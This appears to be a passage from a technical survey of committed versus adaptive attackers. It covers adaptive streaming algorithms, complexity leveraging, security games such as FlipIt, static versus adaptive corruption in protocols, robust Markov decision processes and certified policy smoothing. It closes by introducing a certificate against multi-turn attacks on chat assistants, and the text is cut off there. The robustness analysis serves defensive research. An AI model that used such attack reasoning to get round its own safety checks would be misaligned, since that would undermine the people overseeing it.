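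The privacy method therefore beats sketch switching when the number of changes is large enough, but not at 10,000 changes, at least with the constants in this proof. With 100 times as many changes, sketch switching needs 100 times as many copies, while the privacy method needs only about ten times as many. The privacy method's copies can also be smaller, because each needs to succeed only 90% of the time. In sketch switching with 10,000 copies and a total failure probability of 1%, each copy may fail only once in a million runs.

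Beimel and colleagues combine this method with fresh randomness. Their system runs about √T copies for T steps, then restarts them all on the current data with new random strings, which restores the privacy budget. It uses only a few randomly chosen copies for each answer. They apply this to finding the smallest total weight of links whose removal splits a network in two. For a network of n nodes, each update or query takes about n^(3/4) time, compared with n^(1/2) for the best algorithm against committed updates. With 10,000 nodes, that is about 1,000 steps instead of 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The previous approach for adaptive updates took time proportional to the number of links, which could be tens of millions.

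Restarting from the full network would be too slow to achieve this, so Beimel and colleagues partly refresh a smaller summary of it. The summary has to withstand just a "blinking" attacker, who sees the outputs only in batches at each refresh.

Noise makes answers private only if it is large enough for the number of answers given, and a system that keeps answering after it has used up its privacy budget no longer has a guarantee. The guarantee also requires that the attacker see only the private answers. Woodruff and Zhou consider a much stronger "white-box" attacker, who sees the algorithm's internal state and random draws. Against this attacker, no algorithm can in general estimate a norm with much less memory than storing the data would take. Cryptographic methods can still protect some estimates if the attacker has limited computing power.

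### Removing the randomness

Committed and adaptive attackers are equally strong against a deterministic system, so the difficulty is finding a deterministic system that is good enough. The theorem by Ben-David and colleagues mentioned earlier can help by showing that if a randomized algorithm has competitive ratio c against all adaptive offline adversaries, who serve their own requests only at the end, some deterministic algorithm also has ratio c.

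The proof treats the problem as a game between a requester and an answerer, who both see every move. The requester wins if the answerer's cost exceeds the limit set by the ratio c. Suppose the requester had a strategy that won against every possible series of answers. It would beat every deterministic algorithm, and therefore every randomized one, since a randomized algorithm picks a deterministic one at random. This contradicts the assumption that some randomized algorithm stays within the limit.

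The requester therefore has no winning strategy from the starting position. Whenever the requester can't force a win, the answerer has a reply to each request that keeps it that way. If every reply to some request lost, the requester could force a win by making that request. An answerer who always chooses such a safe reply never loses, and this rule is a deterministic algorithm. The argument works only if the set of possible answers is finite, because otherwise there might be no limit on how many moves the requester needs to win.

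This proves only that the algorithm exists. Choosing the right reply requires knowing whether the requester can force a win at any point in the future, and there may be no way to compute that. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game by Deng and Mahajan in which a computable randomized algorithm achieves a ratio of 1, but no computable deterministic algorithm achieves any finite ratio. But for a class of problems that includes moving a fixed number of servers between finitely many locations, Ben-David and colleagues build a deterministic algorithm whose ratio is as close to c as desired.

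A guarantee against adaptive online adversaries, who must serve each request immediately, gives a weaker result. If a randomized algorithm has ratio c against them, a deterministic algorithm with ratio c² exists. For example, a randomized ratio of 5 guarantees that some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of at most 25.

A ratio proved only against committed adversaries does not imply that a deterministic algorithm can match it. In the paging example with a 100-page cache, the best randomized algorithm has a ratio of 5.19 against committed adversaries, but no deterministic algorithm has a ratio below 100. The theorem therefore does not apply to a ratio proved only for request lists fixed in advance.

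A more common mistake is to fix a random seed and keep the old guarantee. If the random-digit system always uses a seed that makes it print 7, V_A equals V_C, but both are 100% because an attacker can send 7 every time. The original 10% was an average over all ten digits. Setting a language model's temperature to zero has the same problem. Even if this made its replies fully predictable, failure rates measured on randomly sampled replies would not apply to the new system, so V_C would need a new bound.

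### Guessing the attacker's choices

Cryptographers often find it easier to prove a protocol secure if the attacker announces an important choice at the start, such as which participant to attack. By guessing that choice, they can then extend the proof to attackers who make it during the run. This technique is called *complexity leveraging*.

Suppose that the attacker chooses one of M options during the run, and that any attacker who announces the choice beforehand succeeds with probability at most ε. Given an attacker who chooses adaptively and succeeds with probability v, one can construct an attacker who announces the choice as follows. It picks one of the M options at random, announces it, and then runs the adaptive attacker. If the adaptive attacker makes the announced choice, the attack continues; otherwise, it gives up. The guess is right with probability 1/M, regardless of what the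 adaptive attacker does, so the new attacker succeeds with probability v/M. This can't exceed ε, and therefore

v ≤ M · ε.

If the attacker chooses one of 1,000 participants to take over, the proof loses a factor of 1,000, which is often acceptable. If the attacker can take over any subset of a group of 100, the proof loses a factor of 2^100, so keeping v below 2^−80 requires ε below 2^−180. This usually requires longer keys and a stronger assumption about how hard the underlying problem is.

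The guess must stay hidden until the attacker has made the real choice. If the proof prepares the guessed participant's key differently and the attacker can detect this, the attacker could always choose someone else. The guess would then never be right, and the factor 1/M would be wrong. A proof is also suspect if it accounts for only one guess when the attacker makes several choices. Guessing three choices among 1,000 participants, for instance, can weaken the guarantee by a factor of up to a billion.

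Many security proofs transform the real protocol into an obviously secure one through a series of small changes, and show that the attacker can hardly notice any of them. A single change may depend on only a few of the attacker's choices, even though the complete proof may refer to all of them. *The Cost of Adaptivity in Security Games on Graphs* (Kamath, Klein and colleagues, 2021) credits Jafargholi and colleagues (2017) with a general framework for proving adaptive security by guessing only the information each step needs, which weakens the guarantee less than guessing every choice would.

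Suppose the choices amount to n bits, there are ℓ changes, and each change depends on only w bits of information about the choices. Guessing all n bits makes the attacker's overall advantage smaller by a factor of 2^n. But for any one change, the versions before and after it treat the other n − w bits in the same way, so guessing those bits shrinks the difference between the two versions by exactly 2^(n−w). This factor appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. If an attacker who announces the w bits notices each change with advantage at most ε, the total advantage of an adaptive attacker is at most

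ℓ · 2^w · ε.

With 100 yes-or-no choices, 200 changes and six bits per change, the loss is 200 × 2^6 = 12,800 instead of 2^100. The designer has to find a series of changes that each need little information, which may require more changes. The w bits must also be enough to define both versions completely. If the proof of one change also depends on another of the attacker's future choices, the smaller factor doesn't apply.

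*Compact Adaptively Secure ABE for NC1 from k Lin* (2022) uses a refinement of this framework for attribute-based encryption, in which a key opens a message only if certain attributes satisfy a policy. Its proof has only a polynomial loss. For some other protocols, Kamath and colleagues prove lower bounds on the loss that nearly match the framework's upper bounds. These lower bounds limit how far the security proofs can reduce the loss, but they don't by themselves provide an attack.

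If the attacker's only adaptive choice is which service to query next, guessing may be unnecessary, because the attacker can commit to a fixed order by querying every service in turn and ignoring the answers it doesn't need. *Adaptive versus Static Multi-oracle Algorithms, and Quantum Security of a Split-key PRF* (2022) points out that this can greatly increase the number of queries to one service. Suppose an attacker computes a hash function a million times and asks a key holder ten questions. If it queries both in turn, it asks the key holder about a million questions, which can make a bound that depends on that number useless. The paper gives a better conversion that only mildly increases the number of queries to each service.

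### Matching the method to the system

| Method | Kind of system it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every-history bound | One with a provable limit on failure in every reachable state and a modest number of turns | A proof that covers the worst history |
| Fresh randomness | One whose answers don't depend on old random draws, or that can restart cheaply | New copies or frequent restarts |
| Sketch switching or computation paths | A data stream whose approximate answer rarely changes | About λ copies, or one copy with a tiny failure probability |
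| Differential privacy | A system that publishes numerical estimates which change very often | About √λ copies, with large constants |
| Removing the randomness | One with a good deterministic algorithm, especially if attackers can see its random draws | Often much worse performance |
| Guessing the attacker's choices | A cryptographic protocol in which the proof needs few choices in advance and longer keys can make failure extremely unlikely | A factor of M, or ℓ · 2^w with partial guessing |

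## Choosing a defence in security protocols and games

In many security problems, a defender has to decide how to use limited resources, such as guards or password changes. The best choice depends on what the attacker sees before acting.

Suppose one guard protects two buildings, and a thief will break into one of them tonight. The guard picks a building by tossing a coin. A thief who has to choose beforehand finds the building unguarded half the time, but one who can see where the guard is standing always succeeds by going to the other building.

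If the buildings differ in value, the best defence differs between the two thieves. Suppose a theft costs £3 million at building A and £1 million at building B, and the guard stands at A with probability p. A committed thief who knows p takes, on average, £3(1 − p) million from A or £p million from B. The defender does best by making these equal, which gives p = 3/4 and an average loss of £750,000.

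Against a thief who sees the guard, the same plan loses £1 million on three nights in four and £3 million on the fourth, an average of £1.5 million a night. The defender should instead keep the guard at A every night and lose £1 million a night. Compared with this fixed defence, randomizing saves £250,000 a night against the committed thief but costs an extra £500,000 a night against the thief who sees the guard.

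### Seeing the odds and seeing the guard

The committed thief in this example knows the guard's probabilities, perhaps from watching the buildings for months, but not where the guard is tonight. Much of the research on security games assumes this kind of attacker and uses the *Stackelberg* model, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. The defender is the leader and commits to a *mixed strategy*, which is a set of probabilities. The attacker then picks a target without seeing the actual draw, so it is still committed in the sense used so far.

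*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on this model. ARMOR schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigns armed air marshals to flights.

A small game from the paper shows that being observed can help the leader. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

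| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader prefers a whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits publicly to choosing a or b with equal probability, c and d are equally good for the follower. Making b very slightly more likely makes the follower prefer d, and the leader gets almost 2.5 on average.

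A defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has done surveillance. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore ask when the defender can use the same mixed strategy in both cases. In their model, the attacker attacks one target, and covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Each patrol or marshal follows a schedule that covers one or more targets.

If a patrol able to cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every optimal defender strategy against an observing attacker is also a *Nash equilibrium* strategy against one who doesn't observe. In such an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. There may be several equilibria, but any equilibrium strategy of the defender's forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's, so the defender doesn't need to guess which one the attacker is playing.

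The proof first shows that the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. Suppose a strategy that is optimal against an attacker who observes it left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could switch to a minimizing strategy and then, as the condition permits, remove a little coverage from the attacker's favourite targets so that they remained its favourites. Those targets would still have more coverage than under the original strategy, so the defender would do better, which contradicts the assumption that the original was optimal.

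The airport patrols meet the condition because each covers a single target, but the air marshals' schedules don't, because marshals have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one marshal can cover either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4.

| Payoff if covered / uncovered | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flights 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
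| Attacker | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

The defender would much rather have the attack fall on flight 1 than on flight 2. If the marshal covers the first pair with probability c, the attacker gets 5 − 3c from flight 1 and 4 − c from flight 2. Flight 1 is at least as attractive up to c = 1/2, so against an observing attacker the defender stops there and gets 9.5. (As before, a tiny adjustment breaks the tie.)

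An attacker who doesn't observe will still never choose flights 3 or 4, so the defender has no reason to cover them. The defender therefore covers the first pair every time. The attacker expects this and attacks flight 2, so the defender gets −2.

If the marshal could protect flight 2 alone, the defender could always cover flight 2 and cover flight 1 two thirds of the time. This strategy would be optimal against an attacker who observes it and an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't. The defender would still get about 9.7 if the attacker chose flight 1 but −2 if the attacker chose flight 2. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a marshal could in principle fly one leg as a civilian. However, the marshal would have to commit to not intervening if that flight were hijacked, and the attacker would have to believe it.

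In simulated games that violate the condition, the two strategies usually coincide anyway. They often differ when the attacker can attack several targets at once. None of these results covers an attacker who sees where today's patrol is.

### FlipIt

When a defender acts repeatedly, an attacker may learn about its past moves without seeing the next one. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies this case with a game in which two players compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move at any time, and moving gives that player control until the other one moves. For example, the defender moves by resetting the password, and the attacker by stealing the new one. Neither player sees the other's moves as they happen, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each move lowers the score of the player who makes it.

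Each player's benefit is

(share of time in control) − (cost per move) × (moves per unit of time).

Suppose the defender resets a password once a day on average. A *periodic* defender resets it exactly every 24 hours, starting at a random time. An *exponential* defender draws each gap between resets from an exponential distribution with a mean of one day, so some gaps last minutes and others last days.

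The periodic schedule is better against an attacker who takes over once a day without feedback. Such an attacker arrives at a random point in a 24-hour gap and keeps control for 12 hours on average, so each side has control half the time. With exponential gaps, the attacker is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one, so the average wait for the next reset is a full day and the defender's share of control falls to 36.8%. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, among schedules with independent random gaps and the same average rate, the periodic one is best against attackers who also use schedules with independent random gaps.

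The ranking changes if the attacker learns, on each move, exactly when the defender last moved. Someone with a stolen password might discover this by trying to log in at different times. If the defender resets the password periodically, one such observation reveals every future reset. The attacker can then steal the password just after each reset and stay in control almost all the time.

Learning when the last reset happened doesn't help an attacker against an exponential defender, because the exponential distribution is *memoryless*. The chance of a reset in the next hour is about 4.1%, whether the last one was five minutes or three days ago. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best response is to move at regular intervals, ignoring what it learns, or not to move at all.

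To find the best interval δ, let λ be the defender's average number of resets per day and k_1 the attacker's cost per move. After each move, the attacker still has control t days later with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over an interval of length δ, its share of control is

(1 − e^(−λδ)) / (λδ).

Subtracting the cost k_1/δ and maximizing over δ gives the condition

e^(−λδ) (1 + λδ) = 1 − λk_1.

If each move subtracts the value of 6.3 hours (0.264 days) of control from the attacker's benefit, then with λ = 1 the best interval is δ = 1 day. The attacker is in control 63.2% of the time, and its benefit is 0.632 − 0.264 = 0.368. Against the periodic defender, the same attacker would get 1 − 0.264 = 0.736, twice as much.

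| Defender (one reset a day on average) | Attacker (one takeover a day) | Defender's share of control |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | No feedback | 50% |
| Exponential | No feedback | 36.8% |
| Periodic | Learns the last reset | About 0% |
| Exponential | Learns the last reset | 36.8% |

The periodic schedule's advantage in the first two rows can disappear if the attacker knows the type of schedule and its rate before the game. With the costs above, such an attacker would move 1.38 times a day against a periodic defender, leaving the defender in control 36.3% of the time. Against an exponential defender, it would still move once a day, leaving the defender in control 36.8% of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that a player can sometimes gain by revealing its strategy, as the leader did in the Stackelberg example.

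A defender whose moves cost little can also make the attack unprofitable. Against attackers without feedback, a periodic defender has to reset more often than every 2k_1, or 12.7 hours, because a takeover lasts half the gap between resets on average. An attacker who learns when the last reset happened can hold the password for the whole gap, so the defender has to reset about twice as often, every 6.3 hours. An exponential defender needs the same rate on average. This rate is its best exponential strategy if its cost per move is less than 0.854 times the attacker's. Otherwise, it should reset less often and accept some attacks.

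The exponential schedule isn't the best possible. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues had the defender wait a fixed time after each move before starting the random gap, which avoids two moves in quick succession. When the attacker's moves cost twice as much as the defender's, this raised the defender's benefit from 0.50 to 0.72. Nobody had yet found the best schedule with independent random gaps against an attacker who learns the last move.

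All these results assume that the attacker must make a full move to learn anything. A thief who can check whether a stolen password still works as often as they like, without making a full move, doesn't need to predict the next reset, since the checks reveal it as soon as it happens. Memoryless gaps don't help against this thief, who is in the same position as the one who can see the guard. Van Dijk and colleagues mention such probes as an extension of the game. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply FlipIt to password resets, cryptographic key rotation, virtual machine refreshes and cloud service audits.

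### Corruption before or during a protocol

In a cryptographic protocol with many participants, an attacker may take over, or *corrupt*, some of them. Under *static* corruption, the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts, while under *adaptive* corruption it chooses during the run, based on what it has learned so far.

Suppose 1,000 parties draw a committee of 50 at random to decide something by majority vote, and the attacker can corrupt 200 parties. A static attacker corrupts 200 parties before the draw, and about ten of them end up on the committee. The attacker needs 26, and the probability of getting at least that many is

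Σ_{j=26}^{50} C(200, j) · C(800, 50 − j) / C(1000, 50) ≈ 2.1 × 10^−7,

or about one in 4.7 million. Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. An adaptive attacker waits for the announcement of the committee, corrupts 26 of its members and always wins. Complexity leveraging can't close this gap, because guessing the committee in advance would weaken the guarantee by a factor of about 10^85.

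Some protocols fail once a third of the committee is corrupt. The static attacker then needs only 17 members and succeeds 1.2% of the time, so a designer might choose a larger committee even against static corruption. Against adaptive corruption with majority voting, enlarging a public committee gives no protection until it has 400 members, because a majority is then 201 and the attacker can corrupt only 200.

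The designer could instead keep the membership secret until the committee has finished. An attacker who corrupts parties one at a time then learns whether each was a member, but not who the other members are. Its chance of winning is the same one in 4.7 million. If every member holds a list of the others, however, the attacker needs to find only one member, which takes about 20 corruptions on average. It can then corrupt 25 more from the list, and it succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. Canetti, Feige and colleagues likewise find in *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* that an adaptive attacker's power depends greatly on how much information it gains by corrupting a party.

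The timing of corruption can also affect how many parties a protocol needs. *QUASI* (Ioffe and Malkhi, 2026) describes a protocol in which a group confirms to outsiders that its members have agreed on a statement. To save work, each party signs only a few randomly assigned symbols of an encoded version of the statement. An attacker can substitute a different statement if the honest parties who contribute leave too many symbols unsigned.

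Because the assignments are public, an attacker who sees them before choosing whom to corrupt can leave parties with overlapping assignments honest, since together they sign fewer different symbols. The proof for adaptive corruption therefore has to consider more possible groups of honest contributors. Ioffe and Malkhi aim for a failure probability below 2^−128 when just under a third of the parties may be corrupt. If each party signs two symbols, their proofs show that 484 parties are enough against static corruption and 862 against adaptive corruption. With ten symbols each, 49 and 52 are enough. Smaller groups might also be safe.

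### When static security is enough

Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues, in *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols*, study when a protocol that withstands static corruption also withstands adaptive corruption. They compare each protocol with an ideal process, in which all parties give their inputs to a trusted party that computes and returns the results. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than in the ideal process.

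In their simplest counterexample, a sender has two secret bits. The sender gives one bit to Ann and then the other to Bob, and each outputs the bit they received. The attacker may corrupt the sender and Ann but not Bob.

This protocol is secure against static corruption. An attacker that corrupts the sender before the protocol starts can change both bits, but it could do the same in the ideal process. An adaptive attacker can corrupt Ann first and read her bit. If the bit is 0, the attacker stops. If it is 1, the attacker corrupts the sender and sends 0 to Bob. If the two original bits are equal, Bob therefore always outputs 0, even though the attacker corrupts the sender only when both are 1. In the ideal process, the attacker would have to decide whether to corrupt the sender before learning either bit, because the trusted party delivers nothing until it has the sender's inputs.

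The protocol fails because it reveals information while the attacker can still change an input. *Active* attackers can exploit this because they can make corrupted parties break the rules, whereas *passive* attackers only read what corrupted parties see. Canetti and colleagues obtain different results for the two kinds of attacker, and the results also depend on the definition of security.

| Definition and attacker | Does static security imply adaptive security? |
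|---|---|
| Canetti's definition, active attacker, three or more parties | No |
| Canetti's definition, passive attacker, few parties | Yes, roughly |
| Canetti's definition, passive attacker, many parties | No, with one exception |
| Dodis, Micali and Rogaway's definition, either attacker, any number of parties | Yes |

"Few" means that the number of parties grows no faster than the logarithm of the *security parameter*, which measures the protocol's strength and is typically related to the key length. Ten parties have only 1,024 possible sets of corrupted members, so an attacker gains relatively little from knowing the right set in advance. With many parties, a protocol can share a secret among a group that a static attacker is unlikely to guess but an adaptive one can easily identify, as with the committee. The exception requires the protocol to match the ideal process exactly and allows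 the attacker unlimited computing power in both processes.

Dodis, Micali and Rogaway's definition rules out the attack on Bob by requiring a stage at which all parties are bound to their inputs, before the attacker learns any outputs. It also ignores limits on computing power. Both features are necessary for the equivalence proof by Canetti and colleagues.

Adaptive corruption can also require different encryption. If the attacker hears all communication, standard encryption is enough to protect the channels against static corruption. According to Canetti and colleagues, protecting them against adaptive corruption seems to require either parties trusted to erase old data or considerably more complex encryption schemes.

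### Attackers who change route

*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models a network under attack as a graph of security controls, such as firewalls and login checks. Breaking one control may expose others behind it. The attacker sees whether each attempt works and can switch to any exposed control. Repeated failures never raise the chance of success, and after a set number of them the control locks the attacker out.

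The defender has a limited amount of delay to divide among the controls, because longer delays also inconvenience legitimate users. The attacker's payoff is e^(−λT) if it reaches its goal at time T and 0 if it never does, where λ measures how quickly the value of success falls with time. The defender chooses the delays that minimize the best attacker's payoff. This is a Stackelberg problem in which the attacker knows the delays beforehand and reacts to the outcomes of its attempts.

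The number of possible attack plans grows exponentially with the size of the graph. Tan and colleagues prove that, for graphs built by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side, the attacker's best plan is always to try the exposed control with the highest index. A control's index depends on its own state and on what lies behind it. The defender can therefore calculate the exact worst case without listing every plan, then adjust the delays step by step.

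One of their examples has λ = 1 and two ways in. An attack on control A always succeeds but takes 2.5 units of time, so it is worth e^(−2.5) = 0.0821. An attack on control B always succeeds in one unit and exposes 20 further controls. Each of these can be attacked only once, which takes 0.1 units and succeeds with probability 10%. An attacker that had to commit to a single path would choose A, because a path through B is worth only 0.1 × e^(−1.1) = 0.033.

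An attacker who can try the 20 controls in turn gets

e^(−1) × Σ_{i=1}^{20} 0.1 × 0.9^(i−1) × e^(−0.1i) ≈ 0.1764.

Falling back on A if all 20 fail raises this to 0.1769. As with the earlier keypad, a fixed list of attempts in the same order would do just as well. Reacting could help if an early step might fail, as with the two role-plays.

The assumption about the attacker also changes where the defender should add delay. Suppose the defender can add half a unit of delay to either A or B. If it expects the attacker to commit to one path, it will strengthen A, which seems to cut the attacker's payoff from 0.082 to 0.050. But an attacker who can change route still gets 0.177 by going through B. Strengthening B instead would cut that attacker's payoff to 0.107, though it does nothing against an attacker who commits to A.

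## Certifying controllers, learned policies and conversations

In the attack-graph model, the defender knew how likely each attempt was to succeed. Engineers who design controllers for robots or warehouses rarely know such probabilities exactly, because they estimate them from limited data. They can ask for a guarantee that holds for every set of probabilities compatible with the data. What the guarantee covers depends on whether the unknown probabilities can change during a run and, if so, what can influence those changes.

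### Nature as the adversary

A *Markov decision process* describes a controller that acts in steps. At each step, the process is in some *state*. The controller chooses an *action* and receives a reward or penalty, and the process moves to a new state. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each new state and depend only on the current state and action. The controller's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In a warehouse, for example, the state is the current stock, the action is the size of the next order, and tomorrow's stock also depends on customer demand.

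*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) points out that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of them are often far from accurate. A *robust* Markov decision process therefore replaces the single estimate with an *uncertainty set* of candidates and judges each policy by its worst result over that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) builds the set from past observations so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence.

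In this model the adversary is nature, which picks the probabilities from the uncertainty set. It may pick them once for the whole run or again at each step.

Suppose a ferry sails east to an island and then west back to its harbour, and a headwind delays a crossing by one hour. The wind is either easterly or westerly, and nobody knows which. If it blows the same way all day, it delays exactly one of the two crossings, so the worst total delay is one hour. If the wind can change before the return trip, the ferry can face a headwind both times, and the worst total delay is two hours.

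A committed adversary could also cause the longer delay, without reacting to anything, by fixing "easterly, then westerly" in advance. Requiring nature to choose once is therefore stricter than requiring it to commit, because it must also use the same value throughout.

### Rectangularity

The usual way to calculate a worst case is *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end. From the island, the worst delay still to come is one hour. From the harbour, it is the worst delay on the first crossing plus that hour, or two hours. This calculation picks the worst wind separately in each state, so it gives the worst case for a nature that chooses the wind at every step.

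For runs that continue indefinitely, the same idea leads to the *robust Bellman equation*,

u(s) = max over φ of min over p_s of E[ r(s, a) + γ u(s′) ].

Here u(s) is the worst-case value of starting in state s, φ is the controller's choice of action (which may be random), and p_s is nature's choice of transition probabilities in state s. The reward for action a is r(s, a), the next state is s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

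An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. The ferry's set isn't rectangular, because an easterly wind at the harbour implies an easterly wind at the island. If the winds could differ, a nature that chooses once for the whole day could choose an easterly wind at the harbour and a westerly wind at the island, delaying both crossings. The worst case would then be two hours for either kind of nature. Rectangularity makes the two worst cases equal by giving more options to the nature that chooses once.

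Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proves that the main results of dynamic programming carry over to robust problems when the set is rectangular. In such problems, the committed and adaptive values agree for a policy that depends only on the current state, provided the run continues indefinitely. Once the policy is fixed, nature faces a decision process of its own. Each time a given state comes up, nature faces the same remaining problem, so the same probabilities do the most damage there. Rectangularity allows nature to combine these worst choices into one table and fix it before the run, and no strategy that reacts to events does more damage. In a run of fixed length, the worst choice in a state may also depend on how many steps remain, so nature may need a separate table for each step.

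If a problem isn't rectangular, the designer can enlarge the uncertainty set until it is. The resulting guarantee is valid but may be pessimistic, because it also covers cases that can't occur. Keeping the original set is often impractical, because finding the best policy for a general uncertainty set is NP-hard. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that only sets that are rectangular across states are tractable for all rewards. A published guarantee may therefore assume rectangularity to make the computation tractable, even if nature has less freedom in the application.

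### What the controller and nature can see

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) classifies these problems by what the controller and nature each know when they choose. Within a step, nature may or may not see the controller's action before setting the probabilities.

Suppose a shop orders one or two crates each morning, customers want one or two, and a mismatch costs £100. If an adversary sees the order before setting the demand, it can create a mismatch every day. If the adversary has to set the demand first, the shop can order at random and pay £50 a day on average. An uncertainty set is *SA-rectangular* if it lets the adversary choose separately for each state and action, and *S-rectangular* if it lets the adversary choose separately for each state but not for each action. Wang and colleagues consider S-rectangular sets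 more natural for stock control, since demand doesn't normally depend on the shop's order. They credit Wiesemann and colleagues with showing that the best policy may have to be random in the S-rectangular case, as it is for this shop.

The two sides may also differ in memory. A *history-dependent* player can use everything that has happened, a *Markov* player uses only the current state and the time, and a *time-homogeneous* player uses only the current state. A nature that chooses once for the whole run is time-homogeneous.

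Wang and colleagues examine 36 combinations of memory, rectangularity and permitted choices. The robust Bellman equation gives the correct value in 31 of them. In the other five, the controller has more memory than nature, so it can learn and exploit what nature has chosen.

Suppose a player opens one of two doors in each round, and exactly one door wins. Nature decides which door wins after a win and which wins after a loss. If nature must decide once for the whole run, a player who remembers past rounds loses at most twice, because each loss reveals one of nature's two decisions. If nature can decide again every round, it can hold any player to winning half the rounds on average. The uncertainty set is rectangular in both cases, so rectangularity alone doesn't make committed and adaptive natures equally strong against a controller that learns.

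The difference disappears if nature may also give each door a 50% chance of winning. The player then has nothing to learn, and even a nature that chooses only once can limit the player to winning half the rounds on average. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that timing and memory don't affect the best achievable worst-case value if the controller may randomize freely and nature may choose any mixture of its options. The same holds for every SA-rectangular problem in which the controller may choose any single action.

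The equation's solution never exceeds the reward that the best policy can guarantee, whatever the two sides remember. When the solution is wrong, it is too low, so it is still a valid guarantee but may leave out the benefit of learning.

The appropriate kind of nature depends on the application. Wang and colleagues suggest a time-homogeneous nature if the real environment is itself a Markov decision process with unknown probabilities. If hidden variables affect the environment, its behaviour may seem to depend on the past, and a history-dependent nature is the better model.

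### Smoothing a learned policy

An attacker can also leave the environment alone and tamper with what the controller sees. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study this attack on agents trained to play games such as Pong. At each step, the attacker adds a perturbation ε_t to the agent's observation, for instance by slightly changing some pixels. Only the total is limited:

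√(‖ε_1‖² + ‖ε_2‖² + …) ≤ B.

The attacker sees the game so far before choosing each perturbation, so it can save its budget for moments when the ball is close to the paddle.

The defence adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent acts on it. Researchers already had a certificate for this technique on a single input, such as an image that a program has to classify. If the program gives the right answer on noisy copies of the image with probability p, then after any perturbation of size at most B it still does so with probability at least

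Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 95% and B = σ, for example, the guarantee is 74%.

The proof compares two Gaussian clouds of points, the noisy copies of the original image and those of the perturbed one. The clouds have the same shape, and their centres are at most B apart. The *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, identifies the event whose probability falls most from the first cloud to the second. Here that event is the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary, and the formula gives its probability in the second cloud.

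This argument fails against an adaptive attacker. Suppose there are two observations, each a single number. An attacker who commits to both perturbations in advance shifts the cloud of noisy pairs without changing its shape. An adaptive attacker can look at the first noisy observation, then raise the second if the first noise was positive and lower it if the noise was negative. The two halves of the cloud then move in opposite directions, so the cloud is no longer a shifted copy of the original, and the calculation with a flat boundary doesn't apply.

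Kumar and colleagues recover the formula by proving an adaptive version of the lemma. They consider only deterministic attackers, since random choices don't make an attacker stronger. They compare each of these with a simple attacker who spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation and does nothing afterwards. If a system succeeds with probability at least p when nobody attacks, no adaptive attacker can push its success rate below the lowest rate that the simple attacker achieves against any such system. The simple attacker only shifts the cloud, so the formula for a single input holds for the entire game.

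The result relies on fresh randomness, because the agent draws the noise for each step after the attacker has chosen its perturbation.

The two attackers may differ in strength against a given agent. For example, one who waits for the right moment may do much more harm to a particular Pong player than one who commits in advance. The theorem's formula still covers both because it allows for the most vulnerable system with the same p, and a committed attacker can already do the maximum damage to that system.

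To use the certificate, Kumar and colleagues estimate performance from 10,000 games without an attacker and allow for sampling error. The theorem covers all attacks within the budget, so they don't need to search for the worst one. For games with many possible scores, they apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each score and combine the results into a bound on the average score.

Earlier methods tried to certify that every action would stay the same under attack, so one uncertain step could invalidate the guarantee for the whole game. Kumar and colleagues certify the final score, which allows unimportant actions to change. In Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average score was higher than the undefended agents' score under an actual attack. An attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificate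 allows, but Kumar and colleagues can't tell whether the certificate is loose or the attack was weak.

The certificates don't scale well to long games. The main Pong experiment stops after one point, which typically takes about 100 steps. Longer games can weaken the guarantee, partly because an attacker who may change each of T observations by up to b has a total budget of B = b√T. With b = 0.1σ and p = 95%, the guaranteed success rate is 74% for 100 steps but only 36% for 400.

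### A certificate for conversations

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues also covers systems with memory, but it assumes the attacker can make only small changes to numerical observations. Someone attacking a chat assistant writes the whole message. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate designed for conversations, called MTCR.

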